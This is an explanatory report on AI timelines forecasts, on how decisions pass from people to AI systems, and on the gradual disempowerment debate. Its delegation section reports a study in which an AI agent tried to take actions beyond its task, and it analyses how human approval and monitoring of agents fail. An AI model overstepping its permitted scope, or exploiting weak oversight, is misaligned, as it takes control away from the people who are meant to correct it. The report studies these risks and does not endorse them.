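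Evidence about the feedback loop itself would be more informative. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) examines each step of the loop separately. The data from Anthropic suggest that the step from better models to more labour is much stronger than Davidson had thought. They are also evidence against the most pessimistic views of how much chips limit progress, because progress roughly doubled without stalling for lack of computing power. Chips could still become the limit as AI labour keeps growing. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion because it changed its mind about particular bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

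A company could test AI's contribution directly by taking AI away from randomly chosen research teams for a few months. METR's second trial suggests this would be hard, since many developers already refuse to work without AI, and few companies would want to lose the time. The next best evidence is how the pace of progress changes as AI takes on more of the research. In October, AI was still mainly an assistant at Anthropic. If it soon does most experiments independently, and computing power grows at its usual rate, a strong feedback loop should push progress well beyond twice the old pace. If the pace instead stays near double, the loop is weaker than people who expect an explosion believe.

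## Forecasts of when human-level AI and superintelligence arrive

Anyone forecasting when human-level AI will arrive has to choose something to measure, decide what level counts as human, and estimate how fast the measure is rising. Forecasts from 2026 have median dates between 2027 and 2040. Their milestones range from AI that replaces programmers to AI that can do every job, so two forecasters can give dates ten years apart without disagreeing.

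### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how many calculations it would take to train a human-level AI and when a company would be able to pay for them. Training GPT-3, the most advanced AI of the time, had taken about 10^23 calculations. Nobody knew how many a human-level AI would take, so Cotra used a weighted average of several guesses based on biology. One guess was that an AI as intelligent as a person needs about as much computing capacity as a human brain.

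Effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how well software uses it, grows as companies spend more, chips get cheaper and algorithms become more efficient. Multiplying these three gains gives its total growth. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's median date fell in the 2050s.

Cotra's figures for spending and chip prices held up well. The large error was in algorithms, which Cotra expected to improve by about 30% a year but which improved by about 200%. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, where the computation needed to match a 2012 program called AlexNet halved every 16 months, and then assumed slower progress for human-level AI. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. If the target is a trillion times the computation used to train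 GPT-3, and physical computing power grows 3.6-fold a year, reaching it takes about 18 years (until 2038) with algorithms improving by 30% a year, and less than 12 years with algorithms improving by 200%.

In 2022 Cotra moved the median to 2040. A year later Tom Davidson published a version of the model that included AI's own contribution to research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. These revisions are one source of the 2040 date, but more recent discussion includes much earlier dates. In November 2026 Cotra, now at METR, said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

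The roboticist Hans Moravec had used much the same method in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010. Computers reached his projected power two years early, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Moore’s Law*. His estimate of the brain's computing power was about a hundredth of Cotra's, but that difference accounts for only a few years. Enough computing power makes human-level AI affordable, but someone still has to work out how to build it.

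### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, models the research process and estimates dates for four milestones. The first is the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second is the superhuman AI researcher, which can replace the best human AI researchers. The third is AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental tasks, and the fourth is superintelligence.

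Each milestone speeds up work on the next. In an example from a defence of this argument on Interconnects, people without AI might need about five years to get from automated coding to a superhuman AI researcher. If automated coders made research five times as fast, the same work would take one year.

The group originally used METR's time horizons to forecast when coding would be automated. But it is unclear how long an AI's time horizon must be for it to replace programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other measures. One is the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The other, which the group trusts most, is how much AI speeds up programmers.

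Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made programmers twice as fast, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain over unaided speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, or double about four and a quarter times. If it doubles every five months, automated coding would arrive in May 2028. Anthropic's staff surveys, adjusted for one unusually strong model, imply a doubling every three and a half months, which moves the date up to late 2027. If AI made programmers only 4% faster, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure, the date moves to 2030.

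Automated coders would still need somebody to decide which experiments are worth running. The group calls this skill research taste and estimates that a top researcher's is worth about four times a typical researcher's. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers, and Lifland raised his estimate of how fast research taste improves. Such tests can't cover decisions that take years to prove right or wrong, where good judgement is probably hardest to learn.

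Once AI does both the coding and the choosing, each improvement in software speeds up the next, as in the feedback equation. In the August version of the model, AI researchers benefit from a better algorithm only after a new training run, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The forecasters then adjust the results by hand. Halstead cut the chance of automated coding by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, partly to allow for things the model leaves out.

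### From *AI 2027* to November 2026

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which an intelligence explosion happens in 2027. The team considered that the single most likely year, but their medians were later because they thought AI could arrive much later than 2027 but not much earlier. Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 by publication, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

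In December 2025 the group released a new model with later dates. A Japanese article on the change, *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* by 一色 (Isshiki), gives the model's central dates as May 2031 for automated coding and July 2034 for superintelligence, and attributes the delay to limits on electricity, data centres and chips. At the time, Kokotajlo's median for automated coding was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032.

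By April 2026 the two medians had moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Both forecasters had concluded from new METR data that time horizons were doubling faster. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and decided that an automated coder would need to complete one-year tasks, rather than three-year tasks, 80% of the time. At his doubling time of four months, that lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months. By August the medians were November 2027 and January 2030.

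The largest shift came on November 10, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. Previously, even Kokotajlo had put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at only 50%. Their main reason was METR's report on Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speedup by November at less than 4%.

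They then estimated in several ways when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. A straight-line projection of the recent improvement in research taste gives July or September 2027. The share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated points to late 2027, and its employees' estimates of their own speed-up point to mid-2028. Among the runs of their model that matched METR's finding, the median was February 2027. The date was later when the runs also had to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

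These methods agree partly because they share data, most of it from Anthropic. The February date has another weakness, because when something happens that a model gave a 4% chance, the few runs that included it may be right by accident, and the model itself may need changing. Lifland and his co-authors looked for a fault in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

The condition about deliberate slowing also matters, especially since the group wants a slowdown and has published a plan for one, *AI 2040: Plan A*. If a superhuman AI researcher had a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 at full speed, and there were a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, the overall chance would be 45%, so it probably wouldn't arrive that year.

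### Surveys and prediction platforms

AI researchers have given much later dates in surveys, and their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In October 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues, working with AI Impacts, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others the same question about every occupation, and the date was 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the second date should be no later than the first, but it was 69 years later.

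AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers again in December 2024. The researchers' median date for AI to solve an open mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). AI solved such a problem in September 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a panel of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and 1,400 members of the public. In June 2026 the panel forecast when human-level AI would arrive and returned to a 2025 question about AI's effect on society by 2040, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Wording has caused trouble here too. The institute reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI does years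 of research in days or weeks. But it had asked what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of progress. An expert who was sure that progress would be moderate could still answer 23% if they expected that share of the panel to describe it as rapid.

On Metaculus, a forecasting website where people can revise their answers at any time, the median forecast from about 1,900 people put the first general AI system in November 2030. The median for a "weakly general" system was September 2027. According to The Decoder, the weaker test includes the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A single system has to do everything on the list, so AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis before anyone announces a system that meets the weaker definition.

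The median forecast on a third Metaculus question is that superintelligence will arrive 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding that to the September 2027 median for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI, even though general AI should arrive before superintelligence. Medians of separate questions don't have to be consistent, and only 357 people had answered this one, but the mismatch is a reason not to treat any of these dates as accurate to the nearest year.

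### Individual forecasts and the range of dates

Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, defines human-level AI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives even odds that it arrives by 2034, and even odds that AI surpasses the greatest human geniuses in 90% of fields within four years after it arrives. He puts the chance of an AI that could produce a century of technological progress in one year, given its own laboratories and factories, at 50% within ten years of human-level AI and 75% within fifty. He doubts that anyone knows how research proceeds when there is far more talent than computing power. New technology may also have to spread before anyone can build on it, however clever the inventors are.

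Dwarkesh Patel had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. On November 13, 2026, largely because of AI's progress in mathematics, Patel revised this forecast and now expects AI that matches the best experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later, in a debate on Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. On the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%, but would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

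| Milestone | Forecaster | Issued | Probability and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo | Aug 2026 | 10% by Jan 2027, 50% by Nov 2027, 90% by Apr 2030 |
| Automated coder | Halstead | Aug 2026 | 10% by Jan 2027, 50% by Jan 2029, 90% by Jan 2050 |
| Automated coder | Lifland | Aug 2026 | 10% by Jun 2027, 50% by Jan 2030, 90% by Oct 2070 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
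| Superhuman AI researcher | Mowshowitz, on thezvi | Nov 2026 | Under 50% in 2027 |
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus | 2026 | 25% by Sep 2026, 50% by Sep 2027, 75% by Nov 2029 |
| General AI | Metaculus | 2026 | 25% by Mar 2028, 50% by Nov 2030, 75% by Oct 2036 |
| AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten | 2026 | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| Human-level AI, from biological anchors | Cotra | 2020 | 50% in the 2050s |
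| Human-level AI | Cotra | 2022 | 50% by 2040 |
| Human-level AI, with self-improvement | Davidson | 2023 | 50% by 2043 |
| AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| AI that matches the best experts in every field | Patel | Nov 2026 | Expected by 2030 |
| AI better than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | Erdil | Nov 2026 | About 20% before 2029 |
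| Full automation | Erdil | Nov 2026 | 50% by 2040 |
| Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2,778 AI researchers | Oct 2023 | 50% by 2047 |
| Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | 2,778 AI researchers | Oct 2023 | 50% by 2116 |

For a claim about 2040, the probabilities given to later dates matter as much as the medians. The Metaculus forecast gives a more than 75% chance that general AI arrives before 2040. Alexander's dates imply about a 64% chance of his milestone by 2040, if the probability rises evenly between 2034 and 2045. In August, Lifland's median for automated coding was a little over three years away, but he still saw a 10% chance that it would take until after 2070.

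### How past forecasts have scored

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It had scored 94% by September 2026. Most people on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to have an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, but AI reached that in April. Superforecasters underestimated progress most, and experts did somewhat better. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

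AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) found that only one of five settled predictions came true. It tracks only a handful of the most prominent claims, so it is a poor guide to the accuracy of forecasters in general. One of the failed predictions was that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. At Anthropic, at least, the main error was timing, since Claude now writes most of the code there.

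Forecasters did much better on the economy, where most correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now. The record therefore supports earlier dates for AI that can pass a test or do a piece of research, but not for changes in how the rest of society works.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their *AI 2027* scenario with what happened in 2025. They found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. For example, they had expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best model scored 74.5%. By August they had raised their estimate of the pace of progress to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's.

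A critic quoted on Second Thoughts objects that the 65% mostly reflects benchmark scores and data-centre construction. AI's speed-up of research, which drives the scenario's explosion, was at only 17% of the predicted level. A reply there points out that AI companies' revenue has since overtaken the prediction. By November the group behind the scenario thought that, if METR is right, the research speed-up was five months ahead of schedule. Research may have sped up that much in nine months. But part of the change may come from a different measure, because the earlier figure was the group's own estimate and the later one comes from METR's work inside a single company.

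AI may soon do this kind of forecasting better than people. In February 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on a benchmark called ForecastBench by 2028, although Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* criticises the summary that gives this figure as very different from the full report. By November AI systems equalled or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. About a year earlier they had still done significantly worse on conditional questions, such as what will happen if a particular party wins an election. Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive "without a deliberate slowdown" are also conditional.

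### Large revisions and possible biases

Median forecasts can change a lot in a short time. On Metaculus, the median for weakly general AI fell from October 2042 to January 2026 within about a year, and has since risen to September 2027. The median for general AI was January 2032 in late 2024, according to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, then April 2030 a few months later, and is now November 2030.

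Forecasters sometimes react differently to nearly the same evidence. Greenblatt (2025) had thought time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. They didn't, and *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* concludes that progress was only somewhat faster than usual, with time horizons doubling about every 135 days. METR's later estimate was almost the same, yet Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts earlier partly because of it.

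In response to one report in November, Lifland moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Suppose he had previously given a 15% chance of one arriving by the end of 2027. To justify raising that to 50%, the new evidence would have to be almost six times as likely if one arrives by then as if none does. METR's finding alone doesn't seem that strong, given its wide margin of error and the evidence that Anthropic withheld. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI then published more detailed data of its own, which showed only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar measure. Lifland also had other evidence, and Mowshowitz argues that many people were belatedly accepting what the companies had been saying for months.

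The forecasters also influence one another. Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time for the coding speed-up than the survey data implied, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. Similar dates from three people who share estimates are weaker evidence than similar dates from three independent forecasters.

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of AI and found that more than a third put it 15 to 25 years ahead, whether or not the person was an expert. They found no sign that people predict AI just in time to save them from dying, which had long been suspected. Moravec's forecast, at 22 years, and Cotra's 2022 median, at 18, fall in the 15-to-25-year range, but the forecasts of 2027 don't. If the 2027 forecasts are wrong, overconfidence in a short run of data from a few companies is a more likely cause than the tendency to predict AI 15 to 25 years ahead.

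## How decisions pass from people to AI systems

An AI system that can do a job has no authority until someone grants it. A bank could own software that judges loans better than any of its employees and still require an employee to approve each one. The timing of the shift to AI decision-making therefore depends on when AI reaches human level, how much authority organisations give it, and how closely they supervise it.

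### Four stages of delegation

Suppose a bank starts using AI on loan applications. At the advice stage, the AI offers an opinion and a loan officer decides. At the approval stage, the AI decides, but its decision takes effect only if an officer agrees. At the review stage, the AI's decision takes effect immediately, and officers check it later and can correct it. If the AI decides alone, nobody looks at individual cases, though managers may still watch the totals.

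*Defining AI Agents* (2026) collects several published scales of AI autonomy. One ranks AI by how much of the work it leads, from tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to fully autonomous agent. Human control depends more on when a person can step in. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which an agent works alone until it meets a warning sign, such as an action it can't undo, and then stops to ask. Owners can choose a different level of autonomy for each task, so one company may use AI at every level at once.

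An AI system may have more control in practice than its official stage implies. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if officers approve everything, the AI is in effect deciding alone. Someone who approves 500 payments an hour spends about seven seconds on each. The paper recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers change or reject a proposal. It also recommends inserting wrong proposals, with the resulting actions blocked, to see whether reviewers notice.

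Advice can also gradually turn into decision-making. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only talk in effect makes more of its user's decisions as the user comes to trust it and stops second-guessing it. The system's own answers help build that trust, so a pre-launch test showing that no single answer can do much harm would not detect the danger.

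### Why organisations give AI more authority

Having a person approve every AI decision takes a lot of staff time. If an AI decides 1,000 applications a day and an officer needs three minutes to check each one, approving them all takes 50 hours of work a day, while reviewing a 5% sample afterwards takes 2.5 hours.

A manager might compare that cost with the losses that approval prevents. The comparison can favor dropping approval either because the AI has improved or because officers have become worse at catching its errors. Suppose the AI makes a bad decision in 1% of cases, each bad decision costs the bank $1,000, and officers catch half of them. Approval then saves an average of $5 a case, more than the $3 it costs. If a better model cuts the error rate to 0.4%, approval saves only $2, and the bank is better off without it. If the AI stays the same but bored officers catch only a quarter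 of its errors, approval saves only $2.50, and the comparison again favors dropping it.

The calculation treats errors as independent, but one flaw in a model can affect every application at once. Averages from past cases also leave out any disaster that hasn't happened yet.

Speed adds to the pressure. A lender that answers in ten seconds will take customers from one whose applications wait two hours for an officer, so the slower lender has to drop the officer's approval or lose business. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, expects that people will compete first against teams of humans and AI, and only later against autonomous agents. Regulators can weaken this pressure by requiring every lender to keep an officer in the process, but that does little about competitors in other countries.

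*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that it becomes impractical for people to approve every action as AI agents carry out longer and more complex tasks. It recommends that people make decisions at chosen points, depending on how risky and reversible an action is, with looser rules for agents that have proved reliable.

### The habit of accepting machine advice

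Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

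A newer experiment gives more mixed results. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But sometimes a physician answered correctly and then saw a wrong answer from the AI. Physicians gave up the right answer in only 2 of the 25 such cases where they thought none of the cited sources supported the AI, but in 15 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. Chanda and colleagues conclude that citations could mislead the physicians, although they were not deferring blindly to the AI.

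The published counts imply that the AI alone was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%, which is better than the physicians did with its help. This is a stronger argument for delegation than the headline result, and a hospital that looked only at accuracy might question whether it needed the physician. However, unlike the cases of real patients, these were multiple-choice questions with the relevant facts already written down.

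In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts dropped a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. This rate isn't directly comparable with 15 in 23, because the 560 include assessments where the AI was right. Across all assessments, Chanda's physicians made the mistake in about 2% of cases. How often people follow bad advice therefore depends heavily on how often they get it, and an AI that is rarely wrong gives its reviewers little practice at catching its mistakes.

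Evidence from ordinary practice also suggests that doctors don't simply copy AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which the researchers could not tell from physicians' notes whether the chatbot had assisted a consultation. They found no significant difference in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans between consultations with and without it. Doctors who question and examine a patient have more information than someone approving a finished decision.

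Approving an agent's actions is closer to what most organisations will ask of their staff. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an agent tried to take actions beyond its task. People who reviewed its actions one by one allowed 40% of the overreaching actions they saw. People who had first written their own rules for the agent allowed 67% of the overreaching actions that still reached them for review. Writing the rules may have made them feel that the dangerous cases were already covered.

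### Where delegation stands in software, finance, government and the military

The most detailed figures are for software. Claude wrote over 90% of new code at Anthropic in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. Coding agents have also spread outside the AI companies. Anthropic reports that the share of projects showing their activity on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, has more than doubled since late 2025. People who use its agent Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

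Besides letting AI write code, people are giving up control over what it runs. Users approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission, according to Resilient Cyber's account of a study by Anthropic. New users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* notes that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, as people do when they stop approving each action and supervise instead.

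In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic approval of the agent's actions the default for most individual and team subscribers, with software screening those actions. In its tests, people caught a disguised dangerous command 13.6% of the time, compared with 89% for the software. Serious unintended harm occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% with automatic approval. The harm comparison wasn't randomised, and people may reserve manual approval for riskier work. Still, the low human catch rate would give a company good reason to look for an alternative to human approval.

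Financial firms let software trade on its own long before it could hold a conversation, because markets move too fast for people to approve each trade. In 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. At that rate, a five-minute delay in regaining control would cost about $50 million. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* therefore recommends measuring how long a person takes to regain competent control of an agent, and what the agent does in the meantime.

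Governments have also delegated decisions to systems with very little intelligence. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, averaged people's annual income to work out whether they had received too much welfare, then demanded repayment. A federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. Officials had accepted this crude calculation to save money.

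In the best-known military case, the Israeli magazine *+972* reported in 2024 that an AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts checked targets independently. If the report is right, officers kept formal authority over strikes but often exercised little judgement of their own. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that such losses of control can be so subtle that people notice them only after giving up their authority.

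### The adoption lag

The adoption lag is the time between AI being able to do a kind of work and AI doing much of it. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates the lag from when AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to when it does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than three years and a 50% chance that it takes less than ten.

Alexander compares AI to the personal computer, which took about 20 years to come into use in most jobs after it had become invaluable for them. AI has spread faster so far. Companies had to hire people to install and maintain computers, but a sufficiently capable AI could integrate itself into a company's systems and train the staff. Regulation is his main reason to expect a longer lag, although he notes that it has delayed even Waymo's driverless cars by only about five years.

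Combined with Alexander's dates for human-level AI, these odds imply a little over a one-in-four chance that AI will do half of knowledge-work jobs by 2040, assuming the lag doesn't depend on when human-level AI arrives. He also expects AI to surpass the greatest human experts before human-level AI has finished spreading. Many organisations could then miss the years of working with weaker systems, when they might have learned where to keep control.

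Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's abilities. They don't expect AI progress to stall, and they criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed. In medicine, for example, AI may discover drugs quickly, but clinical trials still take years. They see this as a reason to ask whether testing could be faster, which would shorten the lag. Narayanan and Kapoor argued earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that adoption trails invention by decades in fields where safety is critical.

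Surveys show that American companies' use of AI can change quickly. In late 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* reported that business use had stalled, and that the share of Americans using generative AI at work had dropped from 46% to 37% in three months. But by October 2026, 40.7% of companies with at least 250 employees had used AI in the previous two weeks, up from about 30% in February, according to Census Bureau data analysed in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026). Among companies with fewer than 50 employees, the figure was between 21% and 24%. The Bureau had broadened its question in November 2025 from AI use in producing goods and services to AI use in any business function, so older figures are not comparable.

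Using AI is very different from handing decisions over to it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of companies used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) cites similar Census figures, in which 95.7% of companies reported that AI had not changed their number of employees in the past six months.

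So far, AI has spread quickly as a tool but has changed most organisations little, which fits Kapoor and colleagues' view well. It is weaker evidence against Alexander, whose timeline starts only when AI can do nearly all knowledge work. The current data mostly describe systems that need a person working with them, and a company may reorganise much faster around one that doesn't. Averages could also mislead, since a few AI companies, banks or armies could hand important decisions to AI while most businesses were still using it to draft emails.

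### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that many sensible acts of delegation could together leave humanity without power, even if no AI ever tries to seize it. They call this gradual disempowerment. The argument has six premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
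2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
3. If AI supplies the work and thought instead, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence in one makes losses in the others more likely. A company can use its wealth to change the law, for example, and the new law can make it wealthier.
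6. If this continues in all of them, people will eventually be unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

In the economy, employers have to pay workers because they need their labour, and companies make what households want because households have wages to spend. If AI does the work more cheaply, people lose their bargaining power and much of their spending power. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions lose business to companies that let AI make them, and more production goes towards what other companies and AI systems need.

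Governments depend on people in a similar way. They tax workers, and they need officials, police officers and soldiers to carry out orders, which any of them can refuse to do. A state that got its revenue from AI companies and used AI in place of its staff and security forces would have less reason to listen to its citizens or fear them. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass and how to write them.

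People have always produced and passed on culture, including stories, beliefs and customs, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI can produce and spread culture without needing anyone to be healthy or productive, so ideas that are bad for people could last much longer.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, and one half of that premise is stronger than the other. People who stop working clearly lose the power to strike, but they don't automatically lose their votes. Pensioners do no paid work and are a powerful group in many democracies. But the states they live in still need everybody else's labour, and no country has tried democracy without needing its people to work.

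### Objections and the case for AI representatives

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people will still own the capital. If AI systems do all the work but own nothing, the income goes to the human owners of companies and data centres, and governments can tax it. People with money would also still decide what culture to pay for. The result might be extreme inequality, but some humans would still be in charge. The post's rough guess is that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI (AI that reliably does what its users want) is a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

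This is a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but most people could still lose it. If a few dozen officials and executives could stop the shift to AI and chose not to, it would be just as unstoppable for everyone else.

One proposed remedy is to give each person an AI representative that understands their interests, warns them when they are about to lose influence, and negotiates for them. Kulveit and colleagues recommend something similar. But Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, argues that companies and states will have better representatives. Someone who sues a large company today faces better-paid lawyers, but those lawyers are human, and an ordinary person can sometimes outwit them. A cheap AI model would have less chance against the most powerful one a company could buy. A company's many AI systems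 could also coordinate more easily than millions of representatives whose owners want different things. Kulveit concludes that people would still need something like a state committed to keeping its citizens powerful.

Kulveit admits that there is no good theory of how much a weaker AI representative could achieve. A modest AI might be enough to tell a voter that a proposed law would make elections meaningless, but winning a contest over resources against a much cleverer opponent is harder.

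Others question whether handing over decisions is bad at all. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that refusing to delegate to a wiser, well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, and compares human decision-making in a world with such AI to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. People already delegate to doctors and pilots without losing control of their lives, so *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts delegation as permanent disempowerment only if people lose both their influence over goals and rules and any realistic means of regaining it.

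A slow process should also give people time to react. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument includes feedback that makes matters worse but none that makes them better, and that it describes societies sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. History suggests that people organise and fight over technologies that threaten them. Jedlička expects major social conflict over AI, possibly before the most advanced systems exist, because people will act on what they think is coming.

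That makes it unlikely that people would lose power without a conflict, though it's unclear who would win. Opposition can also fail to form. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a world in which people profit from handing control to AI, adopt beliefs that justify it, and prefer AI systems that play down the danger. There would still be warnings, but most people would dismiss them as attacks on their way of life.

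### What experts and company leaders expect

In November 2023 Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University in North Carolina, asked experts how AI would have changed life by 2040. It published more than 150 of their essays in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence by 2040*. Because the question was open-ended, the essays offer a range of reasoning that can't be neatly counted as votes for or against, and the experts were not a random sample of any profession.

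One essay predicts that people will "remain essentially in control" for the next two decades, with AI amplifying their abilities in both cooperation and conflict. Its author thinks that by 2040 people may know enough to start seriously considering a graceful handover from a chaotic human-run world to one that AI runs. The author also thinks that a handover before about 2080, whether by choice or by default, would not be graceful.

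People at leading AI companies were already disagreeing in 2026 about whether humans should hand authority to AI. On November 25, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees close to chief executive Dario Amodei agreed that humans will and should safely hand over authority to superintelligent AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*. Three days earlier, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that curing cancer in exchange for all human agency and control was "a terrible sales pitch".

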